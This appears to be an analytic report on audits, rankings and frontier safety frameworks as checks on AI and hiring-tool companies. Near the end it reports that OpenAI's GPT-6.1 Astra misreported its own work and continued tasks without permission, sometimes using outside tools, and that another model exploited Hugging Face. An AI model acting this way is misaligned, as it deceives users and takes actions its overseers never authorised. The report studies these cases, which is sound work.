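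An employer whose audit gives a bad result also has a reason not to publish it. Under US law, an employer can be liable for a selection method that disproportionately excludes a group without good reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring such a case. Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of non-compliance would cost at most $547,500, or $1,500 a day, while a discrimination case could cost much more. That maximum assumes one violation a day, and the city's law does not specify whether each applicant or job advert counts as a separate violation.

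There is some evidence that employers hide poor results. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that removed its report from its website, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not reply to the researchers, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

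Employers may now face less risk of a federal discrimination case. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the protection against unintentional discrimination. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal workplace discrimination law. A lower risk would give employers less reason to hide a low ratio, but also less reason to correct it.

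### What the published audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and job type. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues had earlier counted only nine such ratios out of 386. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an audit can contain many ratios and needs only one low one to be included in the 53%. Gerchick and colleagues also had a year's more audits to examine.

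An unbiased tool can produce a low ratio by chance, especially when groups are small. An audit can compare the selection rates of 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity with the highest rate among them. If each combination had 100 applicants and a tool picked 30% of people at random, the highest selection rate would typically be about 38% and the lowest about 22%, a ratio of roughly 0.6.

All the low ratios in the published audits came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths of a White group's. The others showed no clear pattern. Some of these tools may well disadvantage non-White applicants, but the ratios alone aren't enough to identify which ones.

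High ratios can be just as misleading, because many applicants don't state their sex or race and auditors leave them out of the calculation. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits. In several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

The impact ratio can depend heavily on applicants whose race is unknown. For example, if a tool selects 40 of the 100 applicants known to be Black and 45% of the most successful group, the impact ratio is 0.89, which is above the benchmark. But another 50 applicants may not have stated their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.59. If the tool selected all 50 instead, the ratio would rise to 1.33.

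Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation wherever an audit gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Even that is too high for the published ratios to prove that the tools are fair.

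The rules also allow auditors to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids drawing conclusions from a handful of people, but it often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results. The law doesn't cover age or disability.

For scoring tools, the audit's measure may have little to do with who gets an interview. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 in each group score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, 8% of men get an interview compared with 2% of women. The impact ratio for interviews is then 0.25, which the audit would not show.

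When an employer has too little data from real applicants, the law allows an audit to use "test data" instead, and 16% of the reports did so. One auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores are equally likely to be high for every group, so they can't show how the real tool treats applicants.

Most reports (75%) used data from real hiring, but the rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. Employers set different cut-off scores, so a tool with little disparity in the pooled data could still have a large disparity at a particular company.

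These weaknesses make it easy to overstate what an audit has shown. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not report the number of applicants in each group. An auditor reported that tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Employers who repeat such a verdict in good faith could mislead applicants.

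### What the auditors described

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024, and the interviews help explain why the audits were so uneven. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but did not think it had created an effective auditing system.

Auditors often had trouble getting data. The law places its duties on employers, but vendors usually build the tools and hold the data. Vendors worried about exposing their technology or sensitive information, and non-disclosure agreements sometimes prevented auditors from seeing what they needed. One interviewee described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get data. The city had little choice but to place the duties on employers, since it has authority over employers in New York but not over software companies elsewhere.

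Auditors also had a lot of freedom to choose data. One said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows from a client's records that would give excellent results. Others reported that auditors guessed applicants' race or gender from their names, although the rules forbid this. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women.

The interviewees disagreed about how independent an auditor should be. Some advised their clients on how to improve, while others thought that an auditor who gives advice can no longer judge the result impartially. Many interviewees worked for companies they already knew. Some employers had another department do the audit, on the grounds that it was independent enough. That is a self-assessment by the definitions used earlier, though the employer might present it to the public as an outside check.

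Some auditors saw wider benefits. One said the law made clients think about responsible AI and adopt new language for discussing it. Another said that documenting the system helped ordinary staff see that they could have a say in how the company used AI. Several auditors sold training and advice alongside the audits, so they had an interest in believing clients were changing. Their accounts are fairly good evidence of new activity inside companies, but the auditors didn't identify a tool that a vendor redesigned or an employer stopped using because of its audit results.

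### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), the department had received no complaints and taken no enforcement action by September 2024.

Rejected applicants are in a poor position to complain because they may not know that the employer used a tool or how much weight it carried. The Cornell students had training and knew what to look for, but often failed to find an audit or notice after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. Of the documents they thought might be audit reports, only 31% were.

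In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the auditors called the enforcement system "ineffective". Of their test calls to 311, the city's information and complaints phone line, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

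The state auditors also checked the department's review of 32 companies' published bias audits. The department had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential ones in the same group. These included problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors and the data they had used. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

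Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 companies came from Cornell University's and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of employers with published audits. The review therefore concentrated on companies that had at least tried to comply. Employers that had published nothing had less reason to expect a check, which strengthens the incentive not to publish.

Sources disagree about how far the department could have gone beyond responding to complaints. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's audit concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely uses it. The state auditors tried one proactive approach themselves, searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for employers and vendors that the law might cover.

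The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, closer checks of published audits, and more interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account also includes the city's objections.

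The department has since gained more capacity to enforce the law. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in early 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

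Law firms have a commercial reason to warn about enforcement, but employers have more reason to expect it from an official with a record of bringing cases than from a telephone line that misdirects complaints. The department could use its new staff to ask employers without a published audit how they use their hiring tools. The answers would begin to show which employers the law doesn't cover and which are ignoring it.

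### Whether employers changed or dropped their tools

The clearest example of a changed decision comes from an employer that replied to Wright and colleagues. It said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. This is the employer's own account and the study does not name it, but few cases in this field link a decision so directly to an assurance requirement.

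Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service that some employers had stopped using AI tools, but he gave no number and was repeating what people had told him. Paradox.ai, which sells recruitment software, said that many clients had contacted it with concerns after the law took effect, but those clients may have kept using the software.

An employer that drops a tool to avoid an audit never learns whether the tool was biased. The law may remove fair tools as readily as unfair ones, because the employer is responding to the cost and legal risk of an audit rather than to a bad result. Whether applicants benefit depends on what replaces the tool. Some of Schulman's clients worried that they would reach fewer candidates from under-represented groups without AI. Companies in private equity and investment banking, for example, have often recruited through alumni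 associations and word of mouth, which the law does not require them to audit.

Other employers kept the tool and argued that the law did not apply. In NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), Ben Fichter, co-founder of an auditing company, said many employers were claiming that their tool did not entirely replace human decisions and so fell outside the law's definition. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that employers can properly say they are not covered if human managers play the predominant role. State legislators proposed bills that would have closed this gap.

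Some employers may have responded by giving managers real influence over hiring decisions. That would change how they hire, possibly for the better if managers notice qualified people whom the tool ranks too low. But a manager with hundreds of applications may just follow the ranking, in which case the employer has changed little except its description of the process. An outsider couldn't tell the two cases apart, because in both the employer's website would show no audit.

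Nobody has shown that the law changed who gets hired. Wright and colleagues argue that its design makes this impossible to know, because researchers can't tell which employers use the tools and the city doesn't collect the audits in one place. Comparing audits from different years doesn't solve the problem. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Most gave no version number for the tool, so a higher impact ratio could reflect a fairer tool, different applicants or a more favourable choice of data.

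A better test is possible because the law applies only to jobs in New York City. Researchers could compare how each group of applicants fared before and after July 2023 at companies that recruit for similar jobs inside and outside the city. If selection rates became more equal in New York but not elsewhere, the law would be a plausible cause. The researchers would need the companies' applicant records, including those of people rejected before anyone read their applications, but Local Law 144 does not require employers to provide them.

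## Public audits and rankings that name companies

Under New York City's law, each employer pays for an audit of its own hiring tool and posts the result on its website. Outside researchers can also test several companies' products without an invitation and publish a comparison that names the companies. One such audit, of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, preceded the clearest measured change in outcomes in this field. Public rankings of AI developers apply similar pressure, but they mostly measure what companies disclose.

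### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. All three companies sold access through an API, which lets a developer's program send in a photograph and receive an answer. The researchers could therefore use the products as ordinary customers, without the companies' help or access to their code.

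The researchers first needed a new benchmark, a fixed set of test images, because existing ones included few people with dark skin. Gizmodo reports that darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of one earlier set and 4.4% of another. The new benchmark contained 1,270 faces of lawmakers from three African and three Nordic countries. Quartz's *If you're a darker-skinned woman, the best facial recognition software frequently thinks you're a man* reports that the researchers drew on countries with high percentages of women in power. About 45% of the lawmakers were women, and about 46% had darker skin, as classified on a scale that dermatologists use.

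The researchers then calculated separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. An overall figure would have hidden most of the problem. Microsoft's classifier was wrong about 6.2% of all the faces but, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page, none of the lighter-skinned men. The three classifiers' error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%.

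Security researchers who find a software flaw warn the company privately, give it time to respond, and then publish. Buolamwini and Gebru followed a similar procedure. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of their paper that left out the companies' names. The *New York Times* reported the results with the names on 9 February 2018, and the researchers presented the paper at a conference two weeks later. IBM had responded by then, so the presentation included results from its updated product.

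### The second test

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reran the same benchmark in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. By then, all three companies from the first audit had released new versions. IBM did so 66 days after receiving the first paper, and Microsoft and Megvii took about six months.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same group, August 2018 | Reduction in percentage points |
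|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 30.4 |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 19.3 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 17.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Unknown |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Unknown |

Raji and Buolamwini give the reduction as 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. In relative terms, IBM roughly halved its error rate for darker-skinned women, Megvii cut its rate by 88% and Microsoft by 93%. Overall accuracy also improved at all three companies, so none of them had to make the product worse for other people to reduce these errors.

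The audit probably contributed. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates, and the largest improvements were for the group it had highlighted. Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones* reports that Microsoft collected more varied training images, revised its own test data and improved the classifier.

The timing leaves some doubt about how much of the improvement the audit caused. The first test took place in May 2017, but the companies did not receive the paper until December, so any progress they made in between would look like a response to the audit. IBM's update came so quickly that some of the work may already have been under way.

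The companies could also have tuned their products to the test. The researchers had not given them the benchmark, but the paper contained enough information to rebuild it, and IBM built its own version. A classifier trained to do well on photographs of lawmakers might do worse on other faces. The follow-up did not check for this by testing the products on a second set of faces.

Small scoring choices also made a large difference. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its version of the benchmark, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. The researchers counted every answer, but they left out photographs in which the software failed to find a face. A new version that failed to find faces in difficult photographs would therefore have looked more accurate.

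### Amazon, Kairos and the effect of naming

In August 2018 Amazon's software misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%. Neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. Their overall error rates, 8.66% and 6.60%, were within the range of the three named companies' rates before the audit. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too, so their poor results suggest that being named made a difference.

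This comparison would be much stronger if someone had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Amazon's error rate might have been 50% then, in which case it improved about as much as IBM's did, or it might have been 31% and not improved at all. The comparison therefore shows only that the two companies were behind in 2018, and Kairos was not far behind IBM.

The researchers chose Amazon because police forces were using its face recognition, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the original audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem and said it took bias seriously, yet still had a high error rate. That could mean that knowing about a problem achieves little without public exposure, but Kairos was a small company and may just have had less money for new training data.

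Naming several competitors at once may have added to the pressure, because a company whose rivals have fixed the same fault has to explain to customers why it hasn't. A company criticised alone can dispute the method. Microsoft and Megvii finished a day apart, which is consistent with this but could easily be a coincidence. The fault was also unusually convenient to fix, because better training data made the product more accurate and easier to sell.

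### What happened to the products later

Improvements in guessing gender don't necessarily carry over to telling whether two photographs show the same person, the task police mostly want software for. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on that matching task in 2019, it found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

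The search for better data also did some harm. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from photographs on the image-sharing site Flickr. The photographers had allowed others to reuse their pictures, but the people in them had not agreed to their use in training face recognition. An audit that measured only error rates would have missed this lack of consent and counted the new data as progress.

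In June 2020, during the protests for racial equity in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until a federal law regulated it. The audit probably contributed to these decisions, since campaigners, Amazon shareholders and members of Congress had cited it. But Amazon, which the audit had not named, acted in the same month as the companies it had named, so the protests were probably the more immediate cause.

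In 2022, Microsoft said it would withdraw features including gender classification, even though its classifier had by then become far more accurate on the benchmark. An audit that compares error rates can show a company how to improve a product, but not whether anyone should sell software that guesses gender from a face. The later decisions came closer to answering that question.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

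Raji and Buolamwini described research on the effects of algorithmic audits as at an early stage, and few auditors return to measure the same products. Regular rankings provide repeated measurements. For example, the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that develop foundation models, the large models that other products run on. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check each company against 100 indicators and award a point for each piece of information it adequately discloses.

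*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in the third edition. The rise is the better evidence that the index affected companies, because the researchers used the same 100 indicators in the first two editions. All eight companies scored in both of those editions improved, by 19 points on average. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one.

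Even so, the researchers had changed how they collected the information. In 2023 they searched for it themselves, while in 2024 they asked each company to submit a report, which could include unpublished information. Companies disclosed something new for an average of 16.6 indicators. These disclosures ranged from substantial ones, such as how much computing power they had used to train a model, to much less substantial ones, such as clarifying that they had not used human labour to create training data.

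The fall in 2025 is hard to interpret because most of the indicators changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36, often making them stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but the new edition requires it to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

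The list of companies had also changed. In 2025, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. All four scored below average, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. Roughly half of the 17-point fall therefore comes from adding less transparent companies.

Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Companies' scores also fell by very different amounts, although they all faced the same new indicators. Amazon lost two points and Anthropic five, while Meta's score halved and Mistral's fell by more than two-thirds. Mistral had stopped submitting reports, which may account for part of its fall, but Meta still submitted one.

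A company can raise its score without changing how it builds AI. It earns the point for energy use by publishing the figure, however large. For some indicators, it can earn the point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

Sixteen companies had promised the US government that they would guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. An earlier study found that 11 of them had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues say that some of these disclosures were a result of the index. The two figures are not directly comparable because they cover different groups of companies, and describing security measures does not in itself strengthen them.

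Customers may influence companies more than the ranking does. The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), all sell mainly to other businesses. Those businesses take on some of the risk of any model they build into a product, so they have reason to ask about it. The large developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

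Companies reveal very little about their training data, partly because copyright holders are suing several of them and could use the details in court. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. IBM's score of 95 supports this, since it shows a commercial developer can answer nearly every question.

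### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety as well as openness. Its president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose of the first edition was not to shame anybody, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. However, the summary of the latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), describes the index's aim as creating "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

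For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The table gives the overall grades from three of the four editions.

| Company | First edition, 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
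| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

The leading companies have better grades than in 2024, but small changes between editions mean little. OpenAI's latest score was 2.28, which is 0.02 below a C+. The experts choose how much weight to give each indicator, and one of the seven experts was new to the panel. Either factor could move a company's score by a few hundredths of a point.

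The latest two editions are easier to compare than those of the transparency index, because 35 of the 37 indicators stayed the same. The two new indicators cover military use and how companies respond to serious incidents. They probably affected how xAI was graded. It received an F for current harms after people used its Grok model to create sexual images of minors. Its lower grade may reflect worse conduct, a new question about that conduct, or both.

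Grades also depend on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute sends them a survey to fill gaps in the public evidence, but cannot verify their answers. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part for the first time that winter. Five answered again in 2026, and they received the five highest scores. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise the grade, since taking part is one of the indicators.

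Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks before the July 2026 edition, but approaching legal deadlines in the EU and the United States gave them a stronger reason to do so than a grade did. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause development, and Anthropic still kept its C+ and first place. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats the retreat from these promises as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding.

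More costly practices have hardly spread. The 2026 edition reported that none of the companies ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model it assessed. Such a trial is a controlled experiment that measures whether access to a model makes people better at causing serious harm. The edition also reported that almost none of the companies had obtained a truly independent review of their safety tests. The previous edition already included both practices among its indicators, so the companies knew the experts would look for them.

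### Companies that decline to take part

Companies can weaken a ranking by withholding information. Fourteen companies submitted reports to the transparency index in 2024 and seven did in 2025, even though the researchers approached more companies that year. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit a business that sells to enterprises, and a third said its staff were too busy.

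The researchers used public information to score six companies that had not taken part, but left out ten others that had also not taken part. A company can therefore avoid a bad score by declining. The Future of Life Institute grades companies whether or not they answer its survey. Even so, xAI failed to answer in 2026 for the first time since the index began, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

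IBM, Microsoft and Megvii had no such choice in 2017, because anyone could buy access to their classifiers and count the errors. Outsiders can test a chatbot in much the same way, but they can't buy access to a company's training data, internal safety tests or unreleased models. Researchers who test a public product beyond its advertised use may also breach the company's terms of service or US computer-misuse law. The 2025 transparency index therefore includes an indicator for whether a developer has published its policy on legal action against people who test its models in good faith.

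## Safety commitments and release decisions at frontier AI companies

Outsiders can usually test a model only after its developer has decided to release it. Several developers of the most capable models have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will decide whether to release a model that may be dangerous. These frameworks are more demanding than most ethics principles because they specify situations in which the company must spend money or hold back a product. OpenAI reached one of those situations in 2026, while Anthropic rewrote its framework before reaching the most expensive ones.

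### How a frontier safety framework works

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the original commitments as conditional. The company named dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and tested its models for them. If a model had one, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards, such as software that blocks dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model. If the safeguards weren't ready, it was supposed to pause development and release until they were.

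OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model would count as Critical if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

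Such a framework sets conditions for a release, but the company itself decides whether they are met. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, usually decide. Unlike the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed, these people have the authority to stop a launch, but senior management is also responsible for the company's revenue.

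In 2023, AI companies promised the White House that they would, among other things, protect children and advance privacy, but these pledges are so general that it would be hard to say when a company had broken one. A breach of a safety framework is easier to date. It happens when a company releases a model without the safeguards required for a threshold the model has crossed, although outsiders may never see the test results that would prove it.

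### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company using documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), compared with about half if both had guessed at random. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

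The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%.

The researchers gave points only where they found public evidence, so an average of 53% does not mean that companies kept about half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company might protect its models well but keep the details secret for good reason. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each point for protecting models against theft went to at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible.

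Other points were too easy to earn. Four indicators concerned ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, and companies whose models generated neither usually received all four points. That added 13 percentage points to their scores, as much as Apple earned in total. Every company also earned a point for reporting what its models could do, which helps to advertise them.

The indicator most closely related to release decisions was whether a company gave its trust and safety team enough resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned that point, partly because they had included safety assessments in their launch preparations. OpenAI scored highest overall but did not earn it.

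The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before the companies signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The White House created no system to monitor what companies did after signing.

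At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies also agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which centre on safety frameworks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. This is good evidence that companies adopt frameworks, but judging whether they follow them would require private test results. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use such information.

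### The threshold that slowed work on Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing, and treated that uncertainty as sufficient reason to act. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

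OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Monitoring its models used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The delays and the computing power used suggest that the company wanted to do more than look careful.

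But the threshold was only one of two reasons OpenAI gave. Another of its models had recently exploited Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI had paused some research immediately afterwards. Even without a framework, OpenAI might have tightened security after that incident. One measure does seem to result from the threshold. OpenAI already required monitoring when it trained or evaluated its strongest models with tools, and after its finding about Astra it extended this to every use of Astra with tools. It is much harder to say which of the two events caused the two-week pause.

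OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A short delay doesn't mean that the framework failed, since it is meant to hold a model only until the safeguards are ready. However, OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were ready.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Internal tests had found it worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

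The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users.

This is unusually good evidence that a decision changed, because the planned launch, the test findings and the cancellation are all public. The standard the model failed is less clear. Jain's statements to the press do not include the score the model needed, the score it received or the names of those who made the final decision.

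It is also unclear whether the Preparedness Framework required the cancellation. The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, such as breaking into computer systems, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. In August, OpenAI had said that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and needed a broader approach than the existing framework. The company may have cancelled the release under this newer standard. If so, safety testing changed the decision but the published thresholds did not, and outsiders would have little to hold OpenAI to next time.

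OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for its decision. Customers who pay for an agent to write software don't want one that misreports its work, so the safety problem was also a fault in the product. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and Siddiqui reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of heavy use of Astra. The company expected its next models to be more capable, which made this one easier to give up.

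OpenAI's announcement of the delay may also have been politically useful. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) noted that it came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while companies faced pressure over the misuse of their models. But OpenAI gave up a product launch just before its annual developer conference, where it has often announced new products.

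The tests probably did influence OpenAI's decision to cancel the release. The reasons above may explain why the company was able to cancel, but they don't explain very well why it did. A company that was only short of computing power could have postponed the launch without telling the public that its model was deceptive.

Customers waited only about a month longer than planned for a new version. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) records that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The cancellation alone doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 was more honest than the model OpenAI shelved.

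### Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause

Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its own framework seven months before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, keeps the company's existing protections regardless of what competitors do. But it turns many of the more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own.

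Its main argument is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI moved towards a similar view that September, when it called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

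Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But a model that passes them may still give little help to someone trying to make a biological weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to measure how much models help, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

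Some safeguards may also be beyond the ability of any single company. RAND, an American research organisation, has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers. It says that meeting the standard is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, write that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold. The declaration would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Agencies in New South Wales had a similar incentive when they chose their own risk ratings. Removing these consequences may make Anthropic more candid about danger, but it also defeats much of the purpose of the declaration.

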